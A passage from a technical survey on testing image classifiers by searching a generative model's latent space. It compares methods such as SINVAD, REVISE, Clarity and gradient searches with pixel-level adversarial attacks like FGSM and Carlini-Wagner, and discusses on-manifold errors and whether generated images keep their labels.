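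Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, report a larger gap. They generated 10,000 tests from each of 100 correctly classified seeds. SINVAD changed the prediction at least once for only 29% to 44% of seeds, depending on the dataset and classifier, while Mimicry did so for 98% or 99%. Their own program, LATTE, did so for 100% without a step-by-step search. For each test, it picks a new image of another class at random, moves the seed's latent vector up to halfway towards it and decodes the result. For one MNIST classifier, a batch took 8.7 seconds with LATTE, 11.8 with SINVAD and 38.3 with Mimicry.

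SINVAD's low success rate would be expected, since its fitness function gives the search no guidance before the class changes. But the three programs use different generative models, and Duan and colleagues point out that they compared complete programs, not search methods alone. They also don't treat a changed prediction as proof of an error.

When one end of a line in the latent space decodes into an image of class A and the other into an image of class B, a tester can use binary search to find a point between them where the predicted class changes. The tester classifies the image at the midpoint, keeps a half whose ends have different predicted classes, and repeats. Ten rounds narrow the location down to about a thousandth of the line. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, used this kind of search on mixed latent vectors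 from a GAN. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the search found faults at a higher rate than random truncation, which pulls randomly drawn vectors towards the average one, and it produced images that were more varied and more often valid.

### Gradient search and the plateau

If the tester has the tested model's weights, calculus can supply the direction. The gradient of a score lists how fast the score changes with each latent coordinate, and one pass backwards through the classifier and the decoder computes the whole list. REVISE, a method by Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, uses it to minimise:

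loss for the target class at D(z) + λ · distance between x₀ and D(z)

The method encodes x₀, takes small steps against the gradient, and stops when the decoded result crosses the decision boundary. The number λ sets the penalty for moving away from the original. The method requires a differentiable model, even though the paper's title includes the term "black-box".

Joshi and colleagues designed REVISE to show what changes to a person's finances would alter a model's prediction that they will default on a loan. One of their examples shows that a search can stay in the latent space and still return an impossible profile. In the suggested profile, the largest bill of the last six months was about 1,549, even though the most recent bill was about 2,060.

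Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022), in *Clarity*, found a similar problem with images. They used REVISE to turn a 5 into a digit that an MNIST classifier would label "1". The search reached the required probability of 0.99, but one result was ambiguous and another didn't look like a digit. They attribute this to a plateau in the classifier's output. The training images include thousands of 5s and 1s but hardly anything in between, so they barely constrain where the boundary lies in that gap. Training also favors a sharp switch, because the loss keeps falling as probabilities approach 0 and 1. Along a path from a 5 to a 1, the probability of "1" therefore stays near 0, then jumps and stays near 1. The VAE makes the jump sharper because it gives most of its latent space to images like those in the training set and squeezes the gap into a thin layer.

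A simple curve shows what the jump does to the search. Let t run from 0 at the 5 to 1 at the 1, and let the probability of "1" be:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − 0.5)))

With a gentle slope of k = 10, p reaches 0.99 at t = 0.96, when the image is almost a finished 1. With a steeper slope of k = 50, p reaches 0.99 at t = 0.59, when the image is little more than halfway to a 1. Running the search longer would hardly help, because the gradient of the loss is proportional to 1 − p and has already fallen to 1% of its maximum. The real curves were also bumpy. In one attempt to turn a 3 into an 8, the search spent more than 200 steps at a local peak and then returned an unrealistic image.

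Clarity, the remedy that Theobald and colleagues propose, trains a group of new classifiers on latent vectors instead of images. The search then minimises:

average loss of the new classifiers at z + λ · distance between z and z₀

Probabilities change more gradually for these classifiers, and averaging over the group makes the gradient less noisy. Averaging alone barely helped when Theobald and colleagues gave REVISE a group of 50 ordinary image classifiers, because it smoothed the jump only within the thin layer. In a shorter 2024 paper, also called *Clarity*, they report 98% accuracy on MNIST for the latent classifier and 99% for one trained on images. They also changed hair colour in photographs of faces, where REVISE with a group of classifiers distorted the face more often than their own method did, for instance by adding make-up or changing the person's apparent gender.

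But Clarity solves the problem by replacing the classifier with new latent classifiers. Its images show the decision boundary of these new classifiers rather than that of the original, which is the one a tester wants to know about. Theobald and colleagues state in the 2022 paper that the method can't serve as a debugging tool for an external classifier.

The plateau is also less of a problem in testing than in explanation. Someone who asks what would turn this 5 into a 1 wants to see a convincing 1, but a tester can use an image that still looks like a 5 and that the model labels "1" with 99% probability. Only the results that don't look like any digit are useless for both purposes.

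*Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows* (Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues, 2026) introduces PLACE, which keeps the original classifier and adds a term to the objective. A separate network, a normalizing flow, estimates how common a latent vector is among real images of the target class, and the search avoids rare ones. On MNIST, this raised the average log density to −120.7, compared with −135.7 for REVISE and −134.1 for Clarity, but the images were slightly further from the originals.

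High density does not guarantee a good picture, however. When Lenkiewicz and colleagues changed smiles in photographs of faces, REVISE had the highest density of the three methods but by far the worst images on both measures of visual quality. In their tests, all three methods reached the target class every time, but on MNIST REVISE took 0.57 seconds and Clarity took 41.13. Theobald and colleagues had described Clarity as about ten times faster than REVISE. Their argument is about the time per step, which is shorter because Clarity skips the decoder, so both findings could be right if Clarity needed many more steps.

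### Searching for errors in a requested class

Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, use gradients for a requested-class search. They tested classifiers of handwritten digits and of German traffic signs, which come in 43 classes. For the signs, their conditional VAE has 16 latent coordinates and receives the class label separately, so the coordinates can represent properties that signs of all classes share, such as brightness and size. For a requested class c, the algorithm does the following:

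1. Draw a latent vector z, with every coordinate uniformly distributed between −1 and 1.
2. Set the change δ to zero.
3. Decode z + δ with the label c, run the tested model on the image and compute the loss for c.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss, keep only the sign of each entry, multiply by 0.05 and add the result to δ.
5. Clamp δ, so that any entry above 0.5 becomes 0.5 and any entry below −0.5 becomes −0.5.
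6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until 20 rounds are complete.
7. Decode z + δ with the label c, run the tested model once more and record its probability for c.

The procedure is called projected gradient descent, although here it climbs the loss. The two-coordinate example can show one round. Suppose the requested class is 4 and the draw is z = (0.40, −0.30), where the tested model gives "4" a probability of 0.90 and the loss is 0.105. With the formula for p given earlier, the gradient of the loss is:

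(1 − p) · (3, −2) = (0.30, −0.20)

The signs are plus and minus, so δ becomes (0.05, −0.05) and the new vector is (0.45, −0.35). The model gives its image a probability of 0.875 for "4", so the loss is 0.133. Further rounds continue in the same direction. After the ninth round, the probability of "4" is 0.49 and the model outputs "9". After the tenth, δ is (0.5, −0.5), and the clamp cancels every later step. The algorithm returns (0.90, −0.80), where "4" has a probability of 0.43.

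That point is 0.71 from the start, while the nearest boundary point is only 0.61 away. The algorithm overshoots because its objective doesn't favor nearby points, so it will move as far as the clamp allows if that raises the loss. Keeping only the signs of the gradient helps on a plateau, because a gradient of 0.000001 produces the same step as a gradient of 1, but it doesn't help where the signs themselves are unreliable.

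With a limit of 0.5 per coordinate and 16 coordinates, δ can have a length of up to 0.5 × √16 = 2. Two vectors drawn at random in step 1 are typically about 3.3 apart, so the search can cover more than half the usual distance between two unrelated images of the same class. The search still stays in the well-populated middle of the latent space, because no coordinate of the final vector can exceed 1.5 in absolute value.

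Speth and colleagues compared the algorithm with random sampling, which decodes the vectors from step 1 without changing them. The failure rate is the share of images that the tested model does not put in the requested class. SpinalNet is a digit classifier that takes in its input gradually. A spatial transformer is a network that learns to crop and straighten the sign before classifying it. The last two columns are calculated from the failure rates and the number of times each method runs the tested model.

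| Tested model | Failure rate, random | Failure rate, search | Errors per 21 model runs, random | Errors per 21 model runs, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, standard network | 0.21% | 14.73% | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Digits, SpinalNet | 0.32% | 23.86% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Signs, standard network | 7.78% | 75.87% | 1.63 | 0.76 |
| Signs, spatial transformer | 1.74% | 44.17% | 0.37 | 0.44 |

Judging by the failure rates, the search finds 10 to 75 times as many errors as random sampling for the same number of finished images, and the gain is largest for the classifiers with the fewest errors to begin with. But each search runs the tested model 21 times, 20 to find the image and one to record the result, while a random test runs it once. For the same number of model runs, random sampling would find about twice as many errors as the search in the standard sign classifier and nearly as many in the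 spatial transformer. The search keeps a clear lead only on digits, and even there it also has to compute gradients, which random sampling doesn't. The search has a greater advantage if people have to look at every image, because far fewer of its images show no error.

Speth and colleagues generated 86,000 sign images, 2,000 per class, in only about seven minutes on an ordinary graphics card. The standard sign classifier's failure rate varied widely between classes. It failed on 1,997 of the 2,000 "Bicycles Crossing" images (99.9%). The lowest rates were 2.6% for "No Entry" and 15.8% for "Stop". Speth and colleagues attribute these low rates to the signs' design, since both have a colour and shape meant to stand out from all others.

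They also note that classes with few training images tended to fail more often. There were 270 training images of "Bicycles Crossing" and 1,110 of "No Entry". The number of images can't be the whole explanation, because the two classes with the most, at more than 2,200 each, still failed 85% and 89% of the time. The VAE learned from the same images as the classifier, so it too had only 270 examples of "Bicycles Crossing", and some of the failures may come from poorly generated images of the sign.

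The failure rates can't settle this, because the correct label in these tests is the class that the tester requested from the decoder. Speth and colleagues report no check in which people looked at the images and confirmed the class, so the 75.87% is a rate of suspected failures. They argue that vectors near the centre of the latent space decode into realistic images. There is some support for this, since the standard sign classifier agreed with every label when they decoded the exact centre, z = 0, with each of the 43 labels. But the search moves away from places where the classifier agrees. If the decoder draws the wrong sign somewhere within reach, the loss there will be high, and the search will move towards it just as it would towards a real weakness in the classifier.

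### Search against random sampling

Byun and colleagues did have people check their images, and the result counted against search. They also use a conditional VAE to generate images of a requested class, but their search objective does not use the label. It rewards latent vectors whose images make the tested model uncertain, on the assumption that an uncertain model is more likely to be wrong.

The method measures uncertainty using dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen parts of a network. It leaves dropout on during testing and runs the model repeatedly on the same image. If the outputs vary widely, the model is uncertain. A second term in the objective, the sum of e^(−z²) over the latent coordinates z, keeps the search near the centre of the latent space. With two coordinates, the sum is 2 at the centre, 0.74 at (1, 1) and 0.0002 at (3, 3).

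Byun and colleagues maximise the weighted sum of the two terms with a particle swarm. Many candidates move through the latent space at once, each with a velocity that depends on its own results and those of the rest of the swarm. The search needs no gradient. The program compares the model's output with the requested class only after the search has produced an image. It discards an error whose latent vector is very close to that of an earlier error in the same class.

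They collected 1,000 apparent errors with each method and then had people judge whether each image was realistic and matched its label:

| | Digits, search | Digits, random | Clothing, search | Clothing, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,324 | 300,256 | 3,617 | 12,128 |
| Time | 17 min 50 s | 5 min 42 s | 23 min 13 s | 6 min 57 s |
| Valid among 1,000 apparent errors | 310 | 663 | 542 | 687 |

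The search for digits needed about 90 times fewer images than random sampling, but took three times as long because each measurement of uncertainty requires running the model many times. Fewer than a third of the search's apparent errors were valid, compared with two thirds for random sampling. A person took 1.7 seconds on average to check an image. Including that time, finding a valid error took about 9 seconds by search and 3 by random sampling. Byun and colleagues conclude that random sampling was the better method, at least with this objective.

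The low share of valid images is not surprising, because an image that makes a good classifier uncertain often lies between two classes. The objective therefore steers a search for a requested class towards such images. The search by Speth and colleagues directly raises the loss for the requested class, which could produce more clear-cut errors or just more images in which the decoder has drawn another class. Random sampling gave similar failure rates on digits in both studies (about 0.33% for Byun and colleagues), so the classifiers and generators were probably comparable. But only 310 of 1,000 images were valid, so many of the images counted in the 14.73% or 23.86% might also prove invalid on inspection.

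Gradient search is much faster than the particle swarm. Speth and colleagues generate 10,000 digits in under 30 seconds with gradients and give a time of nearly an hour for the swarm. These times come from different computers and are per image generated rather than per error found. About 15% of the images from the gradient search were apparent errors, compared with 30% of those from the swarm, but this twofold difference is far smaller than the difference in speed.

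The gradient search requires the tested model's weights. The particle swarm does not need gradients, but the tester must be able to run the model with dropout on, so Byun and colleagues built a dropout layer into their classifiers. Neither method would work on a commercial classifier that returns only an answer. Random sampling would work, and so would SINVAD's boundary search, because its fitness function uses only the predicted class. Mimicry also needs the class probabilities.

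## How latent-space tests differ from pixel-level adversarial attacks

A latent search limits how far a latent vector moves, while pixel-level adversarial attacks, which are older and better known, limit how much the pixel values change. Both can make the tested model misclassify an image close to one that it classifies correctly, but the two methods produce images that look different from each other and usually expose different faults.

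### How a pixel attack works

A pixel attack starts from a correctly classified image x and looks for a small change δ that makes the model misclassify x + δ. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three common measures of the size of δ. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that change, the L2 distance is the Euclidean distance between the two images, and the L∞ distance is the largest change to any pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, raising every pixel of a 28-by-28 image by 0.1 gives an L0 distance of 784, an L2 distance of 2.8 and an L∞ distance of 0.1. Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 on all three measures. Carlini and Wagner caution that none of them matches human perception perfectly.

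The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

One pixel-level attack moves every pixel up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the changed images and a deeper network misclassified 89.4%. The deeper network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. People can still read these digits because almost every pixel is close to black or white.

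Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect to models behaving almost linearly. If a model multiplies n pixels by weights of average size m and adds up the results, changing each pixel by ε in the right direction shifts the total by ε · m · n. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the shift is 3.9, although each pixel has changed by only a tenth of its range. Larger images have more pixels, so smaller changes can add up to the same shift.

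Carlini and Wagner's attack takes many small steps and looks for the closest image that the model puts in a chosen class t. The L2 version minimises:

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(Z_other − Z_t, 0)

Here Z_t is the model's raw score for t before conversion into a probability, and Z_other is the highest raw score of any other class. The second term is zero once t has the highest score, and a binary search finds a suitable weight c. Raw scores work better than probabilities because they avoid the plateau that also hampers gradient searches in a latent space. For one loss based on probabilities, the average gradient was about a millionth near the original image and a half at the nearest adversarial example. The attack succeeded every time on the networks Carlini and Wagner tested. In one case, they fooled an ImageNet classifier by changing only the last bit of each pixel value, a change of about 0.4%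 of the brightness range.

### Moving off the manifold and along it

| | Pixel attack | Latent search |
|---|---|---|
| What stays small | The change in pixel values | The change in the latent vector |
| What a person sees | The same image, perhaps with faint noise | A different version, for example with a thicker stroke |
| Correct label | Normally that of the seed | May have changed |
| What an error suggests | The model reacts to patterns that real images hardly ever contain | The decision boundary is in the wrong place among plausible images |

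An example with only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, shows why the two methods find different errors. Suppose x₂ is 0 in every real image, so the data manifold is a straight line. The correct class is A where x₁ is above 0 and B where it is below 0. The tested model outputs A when this score is positive and B when it is negative:

score = x₁ + 10x₂ − 0.5

The seed (2, 0) has a score of 1.5, so the model correctly outputs A. The nearest point on the decision boundary is (1.985, −0.149), at a distance of 1.5 / √(1² + 10²) = 0.149. A pixel attack therefore moves the seed about 0.15, almost entirely off the line. A search that stays on the line has to move it 1.5, ten times as far, to reach the boundary at x₁ = 0.5.

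Whether the longer search finds a true failure depends on where it stops. At (0.3, 0), the model outputs B although the correct class is A, so this is a true failure. At (−0.2, 0), the model also outputs B, but B is now the correct class. Both images are counter-exemplars for the seed, but true failures occur only where the first coordinate is between 0 and 0.5.

The model has two faults. The constant −0.5 puts the boundary in the wrong place on the line, and the weight of 10 makes the model far too sensitive to changes off the line. Replacing −0.5 with 0 would remove every error on the line, but a pixel attack would still need to move only 0.20 from the seed. If the weight were set to 0 instead, the attack would have to move 1.5, but the model would still misclassify the points between 0 and 0.5. Passing one kind of test is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass the other.

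Training leaves the weight of 10 at its starting value, because each update to a weight is proportional to the value of its pixel, and x₂ is always 0. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves a similar result for small neural networks. If all the training data lie on a flat subspace, the trained network can have a large gradient at right angles to it, and the gradient is larger when the subspace has fewer dimensions. According to *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023), these gradients hardly change during training. Real images do not lie on a flat subspace, so the proof covers only a simplified case.

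### Errors on the manifold as generalization errors

A generalization error is an ordinary mistake on a new image from the same source as the training images. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, argue that errors on the data manifold are of this kind. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Real images lie on a manifold with few dimensions, and an image off the manifold has no chance of turning up in the data.
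2. Pixel attacks produce images off the manifold.
3. A model can also misclassify images on the manifold that are close to a correctly classified image and still belong to its class.
4. Images on the manifold can turn up in the data.
5. Errors on them are therefore generalization errors, and a model that generalizes better should have fewer of them.

To check whether pixel attacks leave the manifold, Stutz and colleagues built FONTS, a dataset whose manifold is known. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Because a formula generates every image, they could search the manifold for the image closest to each adversarial example. This was almost always the original image, so the distance to the manifold was about as large as the whole change. The attack had therefore left the manifold at nearly a right angle, as in the two-pixel example.

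They found the same pattern on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits, where they used each image's 50 nearest neighbours to approximate the manifold around it. They argue that a well-trained model's loss is close to zero all along the manifold near a typical image. The loss can hardly rise in those directions, so its gradient points away from the manifold.

Stutz and colleagues define an on-manifold adversarial example as an image that the model misclassifies even though its original class is still the most probable one under the true data distribution. They searched for such images by changing each latent coordinate by up to 0.3 in the direction that raised the model's loss. On FONTS they could use the true generator. For the other datasets they trained a separate VAE-GAN encoder and decoder for each class to keep the label from changing. The search was much harder than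 a pixel attack, but it found errors on every dataset. The misclassified images included an 8 missing its tail and a pullover missing its collar.

Stutz and colleagues tested a prediction that follows from this conclusion. They trained five classifiers at each of several training set sizes, from 250 to 40,000 images, and attacked all of them. As the number of training images grew, both test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell. The two were closely related on FONTS and EMNIST and less so on Fashion-MNIST, where the decoders were less accurate. For normally trained models, the success rate of pixel attacks hardly depended on test error. This fits the two-pixel example, where correcting the constant did not change the weight of 10.

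Adding on-manifold adversarial examples to the training data also reduced test error, by a large amount on FONTS, less on EMNIST and hardly at all on Fashion-MNIST. Training on pixel-level examples made the task harder, and on FONTS a model needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to reach the same accuracy. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) reports a similar difference for a detector of AI-generated images, which improved much more on unfamiliar images when trained on examples from a latent search than when trained on FGSM and other pixel-level examples.

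These experiments support the argument, but its third step is the most doubtful. Nobody knows the true class probabilities of handwritten letters or clothes, so outside FONTS, Stutz and colleagues had to trust the decoders to preserve the class. On photographs of faces, most of their on-manifold examples were not very realistic, and such images are not on the manifold. The conclusion also concerns the kind of error, not how common it is, because a search can find a generalization error that would almost never occur on an ordinary test set.

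### Concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) give an extreme example of such rare errors in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Their data are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, so a point's distance from the centre always gives its correct class. A neural network trained on 50 million of these points made no errors when tested on 20 million more.

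They then searched for errors on the manifold by following the gradient of the loss in small steps. After each step, they moved the point back onto its own sphere so that its correct class could not change. The search found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

A model can therefore have an error near almost every input even though a random input almost never hits one. Gilmer and colleagues prove that this follows from the geometry of the sphere. If a model misclassifies a share q of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about:

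Φ⁻¹(1 − q) / √n

Here n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹(1 − q) is the number of standard deviations above the mean beyond which a share q of a normal distribution lies. In 500 dimensions, the maximum average distance is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.21 for an error rate of one in a million. Making errors 10,000 times rarer only roughly doubles this maximum, which holds however the errors are spread over the sphere.

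A simpler network shows how such errors arise. It rotates a point, multiplies the squared coordinates by 500 learned coefficients, adds up the results and compares the total with 1. It classifies every point correctly only if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. After the network was trained on a million points, 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside this range, but its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. For a random point, the effects of coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out, but a search can find a point where the total depends mostly on one bad coefficient.

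It is unclear how far this carries over to images. The spheres have 499 dimensions, while the conditional VAE that Speth and colleagues used for traffic signs has 16 latent coordinates. When Gilmer and colleagues reduced the space to fewer than 100 dimensions, their search found no errors. In a small latent space, errors close to most seeds could indicate a much higher failure rate, but the sphere results show that a tester cannot assume this.

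### Early searches with GANs

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, were among the first to search a latent space for images that change a classifier's output. They trained a GAN on MNIST and, because a GAN has no encoder, added an inverter, a network that turns an image into a latent vector. Their search starts from a test image's vector and tries random vectors within a small range of it, widening the range until the predicted class changes. It then keeps the closest vector that changed the class. A faster version starts with a wide range and narrows it. Neither version needs the classifier's gradients, so both also work on random forests.

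In one example, slightly thickening a digit's bottom stroke and thinning the one above it made the classifier read the digit as a 2. In a small study with 20 digits and 13 responses per question, people judged 78% of the time that these changes were more natural than those made by FGSM. Zhao and colleagues assume that a small latent change preserves the label, but they note that it sometimes did not.

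They also propose the average latent distance to a class change as a measure of accuracy that needs no labels. The average distance was 1.24 for a random forest with 90.45% accuracy and 1.61 for a neural network with 98.71%. Across 80 classifiers, distance and accuracy were strongly correlated. But you can't tell from the distance which side of the correct boundary the model's boundary is on. In the two-pixel example, the model's boundary is 1.5 from the seed at x₁ = 2 and 2.5 from a seed at x₁ = −2. The average is 2, the same as for a perfect model. The measure works when weak classifiers have boundaries too close to images of every class, but it can miss a boundary that has only shifted.

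Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, generated adversarial images without starting from an original image. They define an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that people can label and that the model labels differently. Their search starts from a random latent vector for a GAN that accepts a class label. It minimises a weighted sum of three terms, which push the tested model towards a wrong class, keep the vector near its starting point, and keep a second classifier's prediction at the class given to the GAN.

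Song and colleagues attacked two MNIST classifiers with certified defences, which mathematically guarantee that no sufficiently small pixel change can alter the prediction for a given image. For the stronger classifier, the guarantee covered 94.2% of test images against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Five people labelled each generated image, and the researchers counted a success only if the majority chose the requested class. Of the generated images that fooled the stronger classifier, 88.8% were valid examples of the requested digit, though the share was only 57.3% for the digit 1. The guarantee still holds because it covers only small changes to existing images, and these images are new.

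Song and colleagues then increased the size of a pixel attack until it fooled the two classifiers about as often as the GAN's images did. People shown a pixel-attacked image beside a real one identified the altered image 92.9% of the time for one classifier and 87.6% for the other. For the GAN's images, the figures were 76.8% and 78.2%. With a perfect generator, people would be right 50% of the time, so the GAN's images were more realistic but still often recognisable as artificial.

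The errors were also quite specific to the model under attack. Song and colleagues collected valid images that fooled an MNIST network trained to resist pixel attacks. A network of the same design with ordinary training classified 95.1% of them correctly, so few of the images are digits that any classifier would find hard. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) found that ordinary adversarial training, which adds the misclassified images to the training set, quickly stopped Song and colleagues' attack. Their GAN stays fixed, so the classifier only has to learn the images that GAN can generate. The same training did not stop an attack that kept adapting the GAN to the classifier.

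### What people see in boundary images

Kang and colleagues compared the two approaches in their 2024 study of SINVAD, a program that searches a VAE's latent space for boundary images. They reasoned that a pixel search can reach a decision boundary without changing what an image looks like, while a search among realistic images has to produce an image that looks like both classes.

They chose 100 seed images each from MNIST and EMNIST. For each seed, SINVAD generated an image on the boundary between two classes, such as 7 and 9. FGSM and Carlini and Wagner's attack then produced images on the same boundary from the same seed. About 300 participants per dataset each rated 33 images: 10 from each method and 3 unchanged ones. They rated how much each image resembled each of the two classes, on a scale from 1 to 5. The confusion score is:

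5 − |rating for one class − rating for the other|

An image rated 5 for "7" and 1 for "9" gets a confusion score of 1, the lowest possible, while an image rated 3 for both gets 5, the highest.

SINVAD's images were the most confusing on average, followed by FGSM's. Cliff's delta between the two was 0.259 on MNIST and 0.297 on EMNIST. This statistic is the chance that a random SINVAD image scores higher than a random FGSM image, minus the chance that it scores lower. Without ties, 0.259 would mean that SINVAD's image is more confusing in 63% of pairs. The difference is modest, and the two sets of scores overlap a great deal. Each seed had four versions, including the unchanged one, and SINVAD's was the most confusing for 55% of MNIST seeds and 58% of EMNIST seeds.

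An image of static could also get a high confusion score, with a 1 for both classes. Kang and colleagues therefore added up the two ratings as a measure of how acceptable an image is:

| Images | MNIST | EMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| SINVAD | 6.12 | 6.55 |
| FGSM | 6.15 | 6.38 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 6.24 | 6.49 |
| Unchanged | 6.24 | 6.44 |

Static would score about 2, so SINVAD's images were clearly recognisable as characters. Participants also spent slightly longer on them than on FGSM's images, but the difference was statistically significant only on MNIST.

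The study supports the claim that latent changes follow what people see. If a pixel attack leaves a 7 looking like a 7, the correct label is still 7, so any other prediction is clearly an error. However, a camera or scanner is unlikely to produce such an image. SINVAD's images could plausibly come from someone's handwriting, but they often have no single correct label.

### When a latent search produces a pixel attack

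The contrast between the methods depends on the decoder producing only images on the data manifold, and no trained decoder does this perfectly. In the two-pixel example, suppose an imperfect decoder turns the latent vector (z₁, z₂) into the image (z₁, 0.2z₂). This decoder shrinks movement off the line but doesn't prevent it. The model's score is now z₁ + 2z₂ − 0.5, and the boundary point nearest to the seed (2, 0) is (1.7, −0.6), at a latent distance of 0.67. The boundary point on the line is 1.5 away, so a search for the nearest boundary point will leave the line. The decoded image is (1.7, −0.12), which is not a real image and is far from the model's actual errors between 0 and 0.5.

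This also happens with real generators. Defense-GAN, a proposed defence against pixel attacks, uses a GAN to clean each image before classification. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes how a later method broke this defence by searching the images a generator can produce for the worst cases. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) attacks classifiers by adjusting the latent vector of a diffusion system's VAE, which creates adversarial changes that also fool other classifiers. These changes are smooth and spread over larger areas, so a tester cannot rule out an adversarial change just because an image has no speckled noise. Checking whether other models make the same mistake does not help either, since many pixel-level examples also fool several models.

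Diffusion models have the same problem when a classifier's gradient steers the removal of noise towards a target class. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) reports that guidance from an ordinary classifier produced hardly any visible change, while guidance from a robust classifier, trained to resist pixel attacks, produced meaningful changes. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that a diffusion model guided by an ordinary classifier removed lesions from diseased eyes but added only barely noticeable ones to healthy eyes.

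Both papers combine the gradients of an ordinary and a robust classifier. *Back to the Feature* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2025) objects that the result then depends partly on the robust classifier and may misrepresent the one under test. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) avoids a second classifier by running the attack through a diffusion model that filters out fine noise. Wang and colleagues instead adjust the starting noise of a video generator, guided only by the tested model's gradients. Their method visibly changed people's facial expressions, even though a pixel attack could reduce the emotion classifier's accuracy from 98.9% to 0%. A latent search can therefore produce visible changes even when the classifier is vulnerable to pixel attacks.

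Testers can check for these problems by first measuring the tested model's accuracy on plain reconstructions, which are images passed through the encoder and decoder without any search. Kang and colleagues did this with small ImageNet photographs and a ten-class classifier. Its accuracy was 67.4% on the originals, 59.5% on reconstructions from a very deep VAE and 32.6% on those from a simple one. With the simple VAE, reconstruction alone made the classifier misclassify at least half of the photographs it had got right. Testers can avoid this by starting only from seeds whose reconstructions the model still classifies correctly.

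Good accuracy on reconstructions does not rule out adversarial changes, because the search may move to parts of the latent space where the decoder behaves worse. To detect these changes, the tester can subtract the seed's reconstruction from the final image. Subtracting the reconstruction instead of the original keeps the decoder's ordinary blurring out of the result. If people see no difference between the two images but the prediction has changed, the search has probably produced a pixel attack. The nearest-neighbour method of Stutz and colleagues adds a numerical check by measuring how far an image is from an approximate manifold. On EMNIST, pixel-level examples were clearly further from it than images from the latent search. The tester can also repeat the search on a robust classifier, where visible changes would show that the generator can produce them.

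These checks still leave some doubtful cases. *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?* (2024) used a diffusion model to change the class of CIFAR-10 photographs without a classifier. It found a large overlap between the features that people find meaningful and those that robust classifiers learn to ignore. Some small pixel changes may therefore carry information about the class, so a tester should look at the image before dismissing one as noise.

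## Whether a generated image is valid and keeps its label

A changed prediction is evidence of an error only if people can still tell what the image shows and the tested model gets it wrong. Take a search that starts from a handwritten 4 and gradually closes its open top, so that the digit drifts towards a 9. The tester expects "4" throughout. What the test has found depends on how far the digit has drifted:

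| What people see | Model outputs "4" | Model outputs "9" |
|---|---|---|
| A clear 4 | Correct | True failure |
| Something between a 4 and a 9 | No evidence of an error | No evidence of an error |
| A clear 9 | True failure that the test misses | Correct answer that the test counts as a failure |
| No recognisable digit | No evidence of an error | No evidence of an error |

If an image generated from a 4 is clearly a 9, the expected label of 4 is wrong. The test then reports a false error when the model outputs "9" and misses a real one when it outputs "4". An output of "7" is still an error, because it is wrong under either label.

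*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines a valid input as one to which a person can confidently assign one of the task's labels. If a generator alters an image of a 4, a clear 4 and a clear 9 are both valid results, but only the 4 keeps the original label.

A model's prediction can also differ from the true label in recourse, which is advice on what someone would have to change to get a different decision. *Quantitatively Evaluating the Validity of Contrastive Generators for Recourse* (2023) covers generators of this advice. Suppose a generator suggests a higher income to a rejected loan applicant, and the model then predicts repayment. If a person with the new profile would still default, the change has crossed the model's decision boundary but not the true one. The advice is bad for the applicant, but a tester has found a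 real model error. The model is also wrong if the person would now repay but it still refuses the loan, yet a search for changed predictions discards this profile as unsuccessful. People can check a digit's label by looking at the image, but to check a loan profile's label they would need to know whether the person later repaid.

### Validity and realism

A valid image need not be realistic. Riccio and Tonella give the example of a digitally altered photograph of a dog, which may look very unrealistic but still be recognisable to people as an animal. An ordinary photograph of a car is realistic but invalid for an animal classifier.

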